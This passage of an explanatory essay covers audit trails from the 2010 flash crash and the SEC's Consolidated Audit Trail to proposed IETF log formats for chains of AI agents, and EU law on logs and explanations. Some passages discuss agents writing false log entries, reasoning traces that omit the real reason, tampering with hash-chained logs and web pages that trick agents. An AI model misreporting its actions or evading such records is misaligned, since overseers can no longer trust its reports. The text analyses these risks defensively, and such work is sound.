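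Kirilenko and colleagues studied the traders on the other side. They grouped accounts by their trading on the three days before the crash, then compared each group's holdings with the price, second by second. The relationship between holdings and price changed during the crash for ordinary market makers but not for high-frequency traders. Together, the two groups never held more than 6,000 contracts net, less than a twelfth of the large sale. They could pass the contracts along but not absorb them, so the price had to fall until buyers willing to hold them longer stepped in.

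Slides from an early version of the study, also called *The Flash Crash*, conclude that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash. The published abstract says only that their trading pattern did not change when prices fell. This is a weaker claim, because a pattern that is harmless on a quiet day may do a lot of harm when buyers are scarce. The official report relied partly on the study's early results, so its agreement with the study isn't independent confirmation.

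Chilton (2010), a CFTC commissioner, said in *Crash Cart* that "there was no one culprit". An analyst who had read the official report told WatersTechnology that "there was no market manipulation". But in April 2015, US prosecutors and the CFTC charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the E-mini market on several days, including 6 May 2010, the day of the crash.

US authorities accused the trader Navinder Sarao of *spoofing*, which means placing orders with the intention of cancelling them before anyone accepts them. Large sell orders can make other traders expect prices to fall, and the spoofer can profit from their reaction. On the day of the crash, Sarao's program kept up to about $200 million of sell orders in the market. He switched it off at about 2:40 p.m., just before the steepest part of the fall. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016. The CFTC alleged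 that he had contributed to the imbalance between buyers and sellers, not that he had caused the crash alone.

Kirilenko and colleagues' data covers only completed trades, so it leaves out the orders Sarao cancelled. A full list of orders would have included them, but that alone wouldn't have shown what he intended, because honest traders often cancel orders too. To show his intent, prosecutors also used messages in which he asked a programmer for a function that would cancel an order if the market price came close to it.

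More data might never settle how much each of these things mattered. The sale caused the crash only if prices would not have collapsed without it, and nobody can rerun that afternoon without the sale to find out. The purchasing manager, by contrast, could rerun the supplier comparison.

### Following one order through three firms

The SEC responded with Rule 613, which required the exchanges and FINRA to build a Consolidated Audit Trail. The trail covers orders for US-listed shares and options from when they are placed until they are completed or cancelled. Each record contains the name of the reporting firm, what happened and when, the security, and the terms of the order, such as the quantity, any price limit and special instructions.

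Suppose a customer asks broker A to buy 500 shares, and A passes the order to broker B, which sends it to an exchange. A simplified version of the records might look like this (all details invented):

| Reporting firm | Event | Time | Firm's own order number | Handover number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A | Receives the order | 10:15:02.110 | A71 | – |
| Broker A | Sends it to broker B | 10:15:02.131 | A71 | R9 |
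| Broker B | Accepts it from broker A | 10:15:02.104 | B340 | R9 |
| Broker B | Sends it to the exchange | 10:15:02.118 | B340 | X52 |
| Exchange | Accepts it from broker B | 10:15:02.121 | E8806 | X52 |
| Exchange | Completes the trade | 10:15:02.122 | E8806 | – |

Each firm uses its own order number, but both sides of a handover report the same handover number. The system can match A71 to B340 through R9, and B340 to E8806 through X52. If only one side reports a handover, the missing match shows which handover to check.

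Going by the timestamps alone, broker B seems to have accepted the order before the customer placed it, because broker A's clock is 30 milliseconds fast, which the rules allow. Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) describes clock requirements that the SEC proposed in November 2026. Firms would have to keep most clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, as brokers already must. Clocks used only for manual orders and allocation reports would have to be within one second. Firms would also have to check their clocks before the market opens and again during the day, and keep the logs for at least three years.

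Two clocks can each be within 50 milliseconds of the official time and still differ by 100 milliseconds. At the rate they traded during those 15 seconds in 2010, high-frequency traders would trade about 180 contracts in 100 milliseconds. Handover numbers can put the stages of one order in sequence, but they can't show which of two unrelated orders at different brokers came first.

Only staff at the SEC, the exchanges and FINRA may search the whole trail, and only for regulatory work. A broker can look up the data it reported, but academics and the public have no access. Under the original plan, firms report by the next morning and regulators get corrected, linked records within five trading days, so the trail can help people explain a crash but arrives too late to help them stop one.

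The audit trail also doesn't cover futures, and the official account of the flash crash begins with a sale of E-mini futures. If the same thing happened again, investigators could follow the fall through individual shares much faster, but they would still have to get the records of the futures sale from CME and match them to the trail.

### Twelve years and trillions of records

The SEC proposed the audit trail rule 20 days after the crash and adopted it in July 2012. It approved the exchanges' plan in November 2016, and brokers began reporting in phases in 2020. In July 2024, 14 years after the crash, the exchanges and FINRA told the SEC that the trail was fully in place.

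The planners had expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the audit trail collected 109 trillion in 2022 and 154 trillion in 2024. Much of the growth in market data comes from quotes, the prices at which traders offer to buy or sell. According to the SEC, the median number of options quotes per day rose from 8.8 billion in January 2017 to 243.8 billion in March 2025.

The SEC had estimated that the audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. The total was higher because there were more than ten times as many records as expected. The cost per million records was lower than planned, at about $1.60 instead of $3.80, assuming the 2025 volume stayed at the 2024 level. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, the exchanges and FINRA approved a budget of about $156 million for 2026.

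### Who pays, and whose names it holds

The original plan would have put the names, addresses, dates of birth and Social Security numbers of millions of investors into one system. In 2020 the SEC allowed the exchanges and FINRA to leave out individuals' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it also let them leave out the names, addresses and birth years of individuals in the US. A January 2026 order made these changes permanent and let the exchanges and FINRA delete customer details they already held.

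The audit trail now identifies each customer by a code that is the same at every broker. A regulator can follow one person's trading across firms but has to ask a broker for the name, for example through the old blue-sheet system. Leaving out names makes the trail less useful to a thief but slows investigations a little.

Some critics still want to go further. In Randall's *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (2026), the head of the American Securities Association calls the system "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and objects to both warrantless surveillance and the danger from foreign hackers. Randall also reports that a lapse in the SEC's own handling of sensitive data had led to more calls to remove investors' identifiers.

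The exchanges and FINRA ran the audit trail, and brokers had to pay a large part of the bill. Citadel Securities and a trade group sued over the funding plan. In July 2025 a federal court struck the plan down, but put its decision on hold so that the SEC could do an economic analysis. Bloomberg's *SEC to Reduce Audit Trail Funding Costs After Citadel Court Win* (2025) reports that the SEC moved to cut the system's costs that September. The SEC approved further savings in March 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan Related to Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026).

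On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to repeal Rule 613 and run the audit trail itself, with money from Congress. Firms would report much the same information as they do now, directly to the SEC or an organisation it chose. Legis1 lists Citadel, Nasdaq and FINRA among those that had supported public funding. SIFMA, the brokers' trade body, had gone further in *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, blaming the existing arrangement for insular decisions and large cost overruns. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, and the existing system stays in place for now.

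### Orders and instructions

Handover numbers would help with AI agents too. If the orchestrator and the certificate subagent had both recorded the same number for the foundry check, an investigator could match their logs even if different companies ran the two agents. Sarao's cancelled orders are also a reason to record actions that an agent began and then withdrew.

Exchanges and brokers report in a shared format because the law requires it, and FINRA can fine brokers that don't. No general law requires companies that run AI agents to send their records to a common system, although researchers have proposed formats for one.

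An order to buy 500 shares at no more than $20 means the same thing to both brokers and the exchange, but the manager's request for "the best three" suppliers could be interpreted in different ways. A complete audit trail would connect that request to the subagent's answer, "no valid certificate", and to the page the answer came from. Someone would still have to read the page and judge whether it supported the answer.

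Removing personal details from an agent's trace would also be harder. In a trading record, the customer's name has its own field, so a firm can replace it with a code. In a trace, the name might appear in an email, a file name and the agent's reasoning, and a program would have to find all three.

Speech is hard to record, even in stock markets. In its April 2026 release, the SEC lists spoken activity on exchange floors among the areas where it has already changed the audit trail's requirements.

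## Proposed audit trails for chains of AI agents

Engineers and researchers have proposed several formats for recording what AI agents do. To compare them, suppose a traveller gives this request to agent A, a personal assistant:

> Book a return flight to Lisbon leaving on 12 March. It must be refundable and cost at most €400.

Agent A passes the payment to agent B, which belongs to a payment company, with the instruction "Buy a return flight to Lisbon leaving on 12 March, at most €400". B buys a €380 ticket from agent C at an airline. The traveller then falls ill, asks for a refund and learns that the ticket is non-refundable. B and C both followed their instructions. A made the mistake when it left out the word "refundable", but the traveller can't see that, and each company can blame the other two.

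*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) starts from a similar case. A user asks for a cheap flight, three companies' agents handle the booking, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. Without linked records, the user doesn't know which company to ask for a refund.

Their proposed architecture is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), which defines the log format in much more detail, is also an Internet-Draft. Neither is a standard, and the IETF's document tracker lists both as individual submissions. The second version of the log format dates from 19 August 2026 and the second version of the architecture from 7 September. Both expire within six months unless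 they are renewed. In May, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session on forming an IETF working group for this subject in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, but the request was only a proposal at that point.

### One handover in Sharif's format

Every record in Sharif's format has twelve mandatory fields. They identify the record, the agent and its version, the session, the type of action and its details, the outcome and the time. They also show how thoroughly the system has verified the agent's identity, whether the record came before or after the action, and which record precedes it. A's record of the handover to B might look like this (shortened, with invented values):

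```
agent_id:      agent-A
timestamp:     2026-02-03T10:01:00Z
action_type:   delegation
action_detail:
  delegate_agent_id:      agent-B
  task_description_hash:  9c41...
  constraints:            ["at most EUR 400"]
outcome:       success
record_phase:  pre_execution
prev_hash:     e07b...
```

The format stores a *hash* of the instruction instead of the text itself. A hash is a string of characters that a program calculates from a text. The format uses a function called SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into 64 characters. The same text always produces the same hash, and the function is designed to make it impractical to find another text with the same hash.

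If A's company has kept the instruction in another system, an investigator can hash it and compare the result with `9c41...`. A match shows that this is the text A recorded, and the investigator can see that "refundable" isn't in it. If the company has deleted the text, the record shows only that A delegated something to B. The plain-text list of constraints doesn't mention refunds, which is a useful clue, but the list is optional and the refund condition could have been in the instruction.

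Sharif keeps inputs and outputs out of the records to protect people's privacy. This protects short, predictable texts less well. If a hash covers only an airport and a date, a computer can quickly hash all of the about 1.5 million combinations of 4,000 airports and 365 days and look for the match. The draft therefore treats hashed personal data as data that someone may ask a company to erase.

Erasing a record would normally break the log, so the company replaces the record with a "tombstone" that keeps its number, time, position in the sequence and original hash. Programs that check the log then accept the gap. A company could misuse this to remove an embarrassing record, so an auditor who finds a tombstone should ask to see the request for erasure.

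Hashing also removes the agent's reasons from the record. A decision record can include a hash of the reasoning trace, a confidence score, the number of alternatives the agent considered and the policy it followed. In Sharif's sample payment, the agent had a confidence of 0.97 and considered two alternatives, but the record doesn't show what they were. An investigator could tell that the agent was allowed to pay and under which policy, but not why it chose that payment. To find out why A dropped the refund condition, the investigator would need the original request so they could run A on it again. Even the full reasoning trace might not mention the real reason, as the experiments with hidden hints showed.

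The `record_phase` field exists because a log written after a payment can't prove that anyone checked the payment beforehand. If an agent refuses an action or refers it to a person, the draft requires the record to come first. For AI systems that European law classes as high-risk, the record must also come before every payment, every delegation and every other action that changes something outside the system. The label is weak evidence, though, because whoever writes the record also chooses the label. A timestamp from an outside authority would show that the record already existed at the time of the payment.

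### Changing one record in a chain

Each record contains the hash of the one before it, which makes later changes detectable. Real hashes are too long to calculate by hand, so here is a toy version. Add the amount in a record to the previous record's fingerprint, multiply by 7 and keep the last three digits. B's log could then contain these three records:

| Record | Amount | Previous fingerprint | Own fingerprint |
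|---|---|---|---|
| 1. B receives its spending limit | €400 | 0 | 800 |
| 2. B approves the payment | €380 | 800 | 260 |
| 3. B pays | €380 | 260 | 480 |

For record 2, (380 + 800) × 7 = 8,260, which gives 260.

Suppose the payment company later changes the amount in record 2 to €340, so that the airline appears to have overcharged. The fingerprint of record 2 becomes 980, because (340 + 800) × 7 = 7,980. Record 3 still contains 260, so anyone who recalculates the chain will notice the mismatch. The company could replace the 260 with 980, but then the fingerprint of record 3 would change from 480 to 520.

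If nobody outside the company has kept the 480, the forged chain looks genuine. Sharif therefore recommends storing a hash of the whole session in a separate system that only allows additions. Someone could also delete the last few records and leave the rest of the chain valid, so a session should end with a record that gives the total number of records.

In the toy version, the fingerprint would still be 260 if the company changed €380 to €1,380 in record 2. SHA-256 should not have this flaw.

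Records in this format can also have an optional digital signature. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A forger without the secret key can recalculate all the hashes but can't sign the altered records. However, the payment company can still forge records if they are signed with its own key.

### An intact record can be false

Hashes and signatures protect a record only after it is written, so they can't prevent a false entry. If B had logged "refundable fare confirmed" without checking, the false statement would still have an intact hash chain and a valid signature. An AI auditor might well repeat it, as in Arslan's experiment.

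One remedy is to have something other than the agent write the log. Sharif lets agents with little or no verified identity record themselves, but recommends an independent recorder for the rest. This could be a gateway that all of B's messages pass through, which would record the order B actually sent to C, whatever B believed about the fare. Sharif argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to leave anything out. That is doubtful if the payment company runs both the agent and the gateway, because the company has the same reason to hide a mistake whichever one writes the log.

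Other drafts give the signing key to someone else. In AGTP-LOG, another proposal submitted to the IETF, the platform that operates the log signs the entries, so an agent can't forge its own trail. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) proposes that the user sign first. Before A could act, the traveller would sign a statement of what the agents may do and for how long, and the system would publish it to a log that allows only additions. If the statement included "refundable fares only", no company could later dispute that the traveller had asked for this.

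### Following the request from the traveller to the airline

Sharif's chain covers one agent's session. A, B and C would each have their own log with its own clock, and the format has no field for a shared number linking the three. A's record names B, but an investigator would have to find the matching session in B's log by time.

Kühlewind and Birkholz concentrate on this link. In their architecture, each participant records its own part, and every record carries a trace number for the whole job as well as the number of the event that led to it. Records also name the agent that acted and the person it acted for. There are four types of record, which for the trip might contain the following:

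| Record type | Example from the trip | What it can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | The traveller's request, including "refundable" | What did the traveller ask for? |
| Authorisation transition | The traveller's approval changes A's permission from "search" to "search and buy" | When could A start spending money? |
| Delegation | A lets B pay for one ticket, up to €400, until 10:30 | What authority did A pass on? |
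| Action | The airline's system receives B's order for a Lisbon ticket | What did B actually order, and for whom? |

An investigator can start from the airline's record and follow the event numbers back to the traveller. The refund condition is in the traveller's request but not in the order at the airline, so it was lost somewhere in between. Interaction records can also cover messages between agents. If A's company kept A's message to B, the investigator can see that the condition was already missing from that message.

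The action record matters most when an agent's own account is wrong. It is made where the action took effect, so it shows the order as the airline received it, not as B reported it. If B had logged "refundable fare ordered", the two records would conflict.

The architecture offers two further safeguards, and an auditor can require both, one or neither. First, a record can carry evidence of which software produced it and how that software was configured. Second, a company can register the record with a *transparency log*, an append-only list that returns a receipt. Once the record is registered, nobody can plausibly deny that it existed or show different auditors different versions of it. The first safeguard helps to establish that a record is authentic, and the second that it existed when the company says it did, but neither guarantees that its content is true.

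Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their draft doesn't solve the problem of a service that refuses to record what happened, or of operators who all collude. If the airline kept no record, the investigator would have only A's and B's versions. The draft's sample records are only illustrations with placeholder field names, so two companies couldn't yet use the draft to build systems that work together.

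The shared trace number lets an auditor connect the traveller's request to the ticket, but it creates a privacy problem because it could also help companies connect the same person's activities across services. An airline that sees the whole delegation chain learns which assistant and which payment company the traveller uses. Companies could encrypt the number so that only an auditor can read it, or replace the chain with an opaque code when it leaves their systems. Registering only a hash in the transparency log hides the contents but still reveals when something happened.

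### B's signed report on C

The airline may not want A's company to inspect its agent, so A might have to rely on an attestation from B. Tomašev and colleagues give an example that records that a subtask is complete, along with a quality score of 0.87 and the computing time used. B also passes on C's signed statement. A then checks B's own work and uses C's statement to check whether B verified C's part properly. If C delegated further, the same procedure would apply at the next level. An outside body could certify that B checks reliably.

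For the trip, B's attestation might read "Ticket to Lisbon bought for €380, within the limit". This would be true but wouldn't help the traveller, because B had no refund condition to check.

A stricter rule for dividing up the work probably would have. Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should delegate a task only if someone can check the result precisely. If nobody can, the agent should split the task into smaller parts until each part has a suitable check. Before contacting B, A would have had to write down something like this:

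- The confirmation shows Lisbon and 12 March.
- The price is at most €400.
- The fare rules allow a refund.

A program could have tested all three conditions before B paid. The rule wouldn't have helped if A had also overlooked the refund condition when writing the list, but A would have written it with the traveller's request in view, and the traveller could have read the list in a few seconds.

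If the traveller had also asked for "a charming hotel", splitting the request into parts would not produce a test for charm, and the paper acknowledges that a person usually has to judge such things. The trip as a whole can also fail even when every part passes its test. A flight that lands at 23:40 and a hotel that closes its reception at 23:00 might both meet their conditions, but the traveller would arrive after reception had closed.

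### Permissions that shrink at each handover

An agent that delegates should pass on only the permissions the next agent needs. Tomašev and colleagues call this *privilege attenuation*. For the trip, it might work like this:

| Who grants it | To whom | Permission |
|---|---|---|
| Traveller | A | Read the calendar, search for flights and buy one ticket for up to €400 today |
| A | B | Pay for one ticket, up to €400, within 30 minutes |
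| B | C | Charge €380 once |

B can't read the calendar, and C can't charge the card twice. If a malicious web page tricked one of them into misusing its access, the damage would be limited. The token the agent found at PocketOS had no such limits.

Under the proposal, permissions would also expire automatically, and they would stop working along the whole chain if a monitoring system flagged suspicious behaviour. Some agents would need approval from an outside verifier before passing on permissions, because an agent that can do a job well may be a poor judge of whether another agent can.

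None of these limits would have stopped B from buying the non-refundable ticket, because the purchase was within its permission to spend €400 on a flight to Lisbon. The permission would have had to include "refundable fares only" in a form the payment system could check. Narrow permissions can limit how much an agent spends or deletes, but they enforce the traveller's wishes only if someone has written those wishes into them.

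### Liability firebreaks

In a long chain, the traveller can't reasonably audit every agent, and each company may be able to blame the next. Tomašev and colleagues suggest *liability firebreaks*, points fixed in advance by contract where an agent must either accept full liability for everything that happens further down the chain or stop and ask the person for renewed authority. An agent has no money, so in practice a company would have to cover any liability the agent accepted.

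If there were a firebreak at A, A's company would refund the €380 and could investigate later. The traveller would know who is liable for the mistake without needing an explanation of it. Under the proposed scheme, companies then recover their losses along the chain of contracts. A's company could claim against the payment company, which could claim against the airline, and none of them could avoid liability by blaming a subcontractor. In this case, A's company would bear the loss because its own agent made the mistake.

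What the guarantee covers depends on where the firebreak is. If the firebreak were at B, the payment company would be liable for C's errors, but C made none. The error happened before the work reached B, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

The second option, asking the traveller, could make things worse. B has no information about the refund condition and might send the message "Pay €380 for a flight to Lisbon on 12 March?" The traveller would probably agree, and the log would then contain a human approval for the wrong ticket, which the companies could use against the traveller. A useful question would have to mention that the ticket is non-refundable. The paper warns that people who have to approve too many steps start approving them by habit. It also warns against what the researcher Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", where a person has little real control and is there mainly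 to take the blame.

Firebreaks would be stricter for irreversible actions, so B would need to know the type of fare before it could tell whether to stop.

To handle disputes, the paper proposes that the agent doing the work deposit money in advance. The customer can challenge the result within an agreed period, and if the parties can't settle the dispute automatically, a panel of people or AI agents decides it. An error found after that period still damages the agent's reputation, but the deposit may no longer be available. A traveller who only discovers the fare rules weeks later could easily miss the deadline. The authors report no trial of this design.

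### Who let B pay without asking?

Records of the trip can show that B had permission to pay, but somebody must have decided earlier that B could pay without a person looking at the fare. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that organisations record such decisions in the same log as technical events. It distinguishes approvals, waivers that allow an exception to the usual controls, and attestations, in which someone confirms, for example, that an evaluation is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives their reasons, the systems covered, any conditions and the supporting documents.

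The payment company's log might contain this invented waiver:

```
Type:        RiskWaiver
Owner:       Head of payments
Scope:       Agent B, tickets up to €500
Rationale:   The airline shows the fare rules at checkout
Valid until: 30 June 2026
```

An investigator could learn from this entry, but not from a record of the trip, that the head of payments assumed a person would see the checkout page. When an agent buys the ticket, nobody sees that page. The company would then know which assumption to correct and who made it. However, people can write a vague rationale just to satisfy the form, and a hash chain would preserve that rationale too.

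Ojewale and colleagues also propose a method for companies that don't want to share their logs. The airline could give the payment company a signed pointer to one entry, with a hash and a few harmless details. An auditor could then check that the entry exists and that nobody has changed it, without seeing the airline's other records.

Their system mainly follows a language model through training, approval, release and monitoring. It has no standard events for an agent that delegates, retries or falls back on another plan, so it would complement a log of the trip rather than replace one. They also say that their trail shows the order of events but not the cause. In one of their scenarios, a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The trail shows which version was running and who had approved it, but the bank still has to study the conversation and interview staff to find out why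 the customer got that advice.

### The trip on five dimensions

*Auditable Agents* offers a way to compare such logs. Nian and colleagues divide auditability into five dimensions, and an audit needs all of them to reach a defensible verdict:

- *Action recoverability* is the share of important actions that appear in the record, and how much detail survives about each.
- *Lifecycle coverage* is how much of the surrounding process the record covers, including retries, refusals and approvals.
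- *Policy checkability* is the share of rules for which the record can show whether the agents complied.
- *Responsibility attribution* is how much of the chain from the user to the final action an auditor can recover.
- *Evidence integrity* is how well the record resists later changes. It ranges from level 0 (no protection) through level 1 (append-only) and level 2 (hash-chained) to level 3 (signed).

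The trip has three important actions (A's delegation, B's order and C's sale) and two rules (the price limit and the refund condition). Suppose also that C first offered a refundable ticket for €410, and B turned it down because it was over the limit. In the first column of scores, A and B use Sharif's format with signatures and the optional cost field, and the airline shares nothing. In the second, all three companies keep the records that Kühlewind and Birkholz propose, sign them and include the type of fare. I chose the scores to illustrate the method and did not measure them.

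| Dimension | Sharif's format, without the airline | Kühlewind and Birkholz, with the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | 2 of 3 actions, with instructions only as hashes | 3 of 3 actions |
| Lifecycle coverage | Two calls to C, but not why the first failed | Both offers and B's refusal |
| Policy checkability | 1 of 2 rules (price) | 2 of 2 rules |
| Responsibility attribution | 3 of 4 parties (no field for the traveller) | 4 of 4 parties |
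| Evidence integrity | Level 3 | Level 3 |

The two logs are equally hard to tamper with, but only the second can settle the dispute. Nian and colleagues make the related point that if the record lacks a field a rule depends on, nobody can decide whether the agents followed that rule, however many other events the log holds. Without the fare type, the correct verdict on the refund rule is "undecidable", not "no violation found".

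The rejected offer also matters because it shows that the traveller could have had a refundable ticket for €10 above the limit. An assistant that had kept track of both conditions might have asked the traveller whether to pay the extra €10.

The comparison favours the second column by assuming that the airline cooperates and everyone has agreed on a format. The method covers only rules that a program can check, such as a price limit, and Nian and colleagues do not say what score is high enough.

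### Cost and use so far

Keeping an audit trail adds little delay. Sharif estimates that hashing and signing a record takes about 2 milliseconds, plus another 50 to 200 if an outside authority has to timestamp it. Nian and colleagues report on Aegis, a tool some of them built, which checks each tool call before it runs and writes a signed, hash-chained record. In a test of 1,000 calls, Aegis added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, and no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of them. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond, so a user would hardly notice the delay.

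Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks the researchers had prepared, but it wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). It is weakest at recording delegation, the dimension that matters most in a chain. It records which agent made a call, but only part of the delegation that led to it. For the trip, it would reliably show that B had placed the order, but might not show that A had asked for it.

Reading the records takes far more effort than storing them. Sharif estimates that a busy agent producing 10,000 records a day would fill only 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year. A person who spent ten seconds on each record would need almost 28 hours to read one day's log. Ojewale and colleagues expect some systems to generate millions of records and say that auditors will need tools to summarise and search them. Kühlewind and Birkholz list an optional search interface for auditors as possible future work.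 For a dispute about one ticket, a search by trace number might return only a dozen records, which somebody could read. It would be much harder to find every customer whose refund condition was dropped in the same way, because the omission leaves no error to search for.

Stronger guarantees cost more, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that this could leave poorer customers with more of the risk. For example, a company might sell cheap bookings with few checks and expensive ones with full verification. The researchers want a minimum set of checks for payments and health data that every company must carry out.

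There is little evidence that these proposals have been used in practice. Sharif thanks unnamed developers who built production code on the first version of the format and noticed, among other things, that it didn't require a record before an action. Ojewale and colleagues have published a small open-source library as a proof of concept. Nian and colleagues tested their tools separately but have not yet audited a working system on all five dimensions.

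## Who must answer: European law on records and explanations

EU law will soon require companies to keep logs of some AI systems, though it does not require any of the record formats proposed for AI agents. It already entitles people to an explanation of some automated decisions. These rules are harder to apply when several agents contributed to a decision and one of them belongs to another company.

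Suppose a woman applies to her bank in February 2028 for €12,000 to buy a car. The bank's loan agent refuses any application with a score below 50. To get the score, it relies on three other agents:

- The *income agent*, also the bank's, reads her account statements and reports how long she has been in her job.
- The *debt agent*, also the bank's, works out how much she has left each month after bills and repayments.
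- The *scoring agent*, which another firm runs, turns these two figures into a score.

The applicant has had the same job for six years, but her employer changed its name in November. The income agent mistakes the new name on her salary payments for a new employer and reports "three months in current job". The debt agent reports that she has €600 left each month. The scoring agent returns a score of 43, and the loan agent refuses the loan. The bank officer who oversees the agents sees only the score and the refusal.

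### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides most duties for high-risk systems between the *provider* and the *deployer*. The provider develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that whether an agent is high-risk depends on what people use it for, not on how it is built. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The bank built and uses its own three agents, so it is both their provider and deployer. The scoring firm is the provider of the scoring agent.

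| Article | Duty | Who owes it | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Build the system so that it can log events automatically | Provider | Supervisory authorities |
| 14 | Build it so that people can understand its limits, override it and stop it | Provider | Supervisory authorities, for the benefit of the deployer's staff |
| 19 | Keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Provider | Supervisory authorities |
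| 26 | Assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it and keep the logs under its control for at least six months | Deployer | Supervisory authorities |
| 26 | Tell people that a high-risk system is involved in decisions about them | Deployer | The applicant |
| 86 | Explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Deployer | The applicant |

The logging duty in *Article 12* of the Act (current text on the European Commission's website) is rather vague. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must record at least when someone used them, which database they searched, which input led to a match and who verified the result. There is no such list for credit decisions. Logs for those decisions must cover events that help people notice risks and monitor how the system is working, and a bank could argue that start times, scores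 and error messages are enough. Such a log might show that the income agent ran without an error but not that it reported "three months".

Under Article 14, the people overseeing a system must be able to interpret its output, decide not to follow it, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. The officer could therefore overrule a score of 43, but the screen shows no reason for doing so.

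Under *Article 26*, the bank must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, good evidence of this would be a named reviewer, the decisions that person can make, what triggers an intervention, whom they can turn to, and a record of what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisation chart would not prove compliance. Under special provisions, banks meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law, and they keep the logs with the records that law requires.

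None of these articles lets the applicant see the logs, but *Article 86* gives her a right to an explanation. It applies when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal effects on someone, or affects them in a similarly significant way, and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the bank for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The bank owes her the explanation because it is the deployer, so she doesn't have to find out which agent made the mistake or which company owns it. Austria's Ministry of Social Affairs (2025) has commissioned a manual for businesses on responding to such requests.

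### Which duties apply when

The duties to log and oversee high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. A few days before that, the EU postponed them in the "digital omnibus", a package of changes to its digital laws that the Commission had proposed in November 2025. According to the final text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), one reason for the delay was that technical standards, guidance and some national authorities were not ready. Under the new timetable in *Article 113*, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027. The omnibus did not change the wording of these four articles.

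A company that lawfully put a system into use before the deadline can keep using it without additional obligations as long as the design doesn't change significantly. The February 2028 applicant might therefore have less protection if the bank had introduced its agents in 2027 rather than in January 2028. Companies often replace the language model behind an agent, so the exemption may depend on whether that counts as a significant change.

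The EU did not postpone the part of the Act that contains Article 86, and the Future of Life Institute gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rule that classifies the systems in Annex III as high-risk does not apply until December 2027. A bank could argue that the right covers no systems until then. An applicant could reply that the legislators delayed the other duties but not this one. Even if the applicant won, the bank would have had no duty under the Act to keep the logs it needed for an explanation.

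People refused a bank loan today have firmer rights under other laws. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that significantly affect someone and are made by a machine alone. When it allows such a decision because of a contract or the person's consent, that person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved".

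Consumers can also rely on the consumer credit directive, which covers any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person makes the final decision. Article 18(8), as reproduced by Lawplayer, lets consumers ask the lender for a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment. According to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023), countries had to apply the directive from 20 November 2026. Directives work through national laws, so applicants may have to wait longer if their country is late in passing its law.

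Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. For a fully automated loan refusal, the GDPR will therefore often matter more.

### A refused phone contract and a right to an explanation

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" requires. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the assessment, and the firm objected that this would reveal a trade secret.

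An Austrian court later found that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough. The firm had told CK that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". The score it disclosed suggested that her credit was very good, but the phone company had turned her down because of a bad assessment. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, another Austrian court appointed an expert. The expert thought she should get the personal data used, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also thought the firm would have to give her a list of other assessments from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

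The Court of Justice decided that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. The explanation must be concise, easy to understand, and show her which of her data the firm used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, and the firm can't use the complexity of the calculation as a reason to refuse. According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation is meant to let the person understand the decision and challenge it.

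The loan shows why the court rejected both extremes. Suppose the scoring agent uses this formula:

score = 30 + 4 × years in current job (at most 5) + monthly surplus in euros ÷ 50

For the applicant, this gives 30 + 4 × 0.25 + 600 ÷ 50 = 43. Real formulas are usually far more complicated, but even this one wouldn't help her much by itself, because it doesn't show that the bank used three months as her time in the job.

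A complete trace of all four agents would contain that figure, perhaps on page 70 of 200. She might never find it, or realise when she did that it had decided the result. The bank could send her this instead:

> We refused your application because our records show that you have been in your job for three months. If they had shown at least two years, we would have granted the loan. We also took into account that you have €600 left each month.

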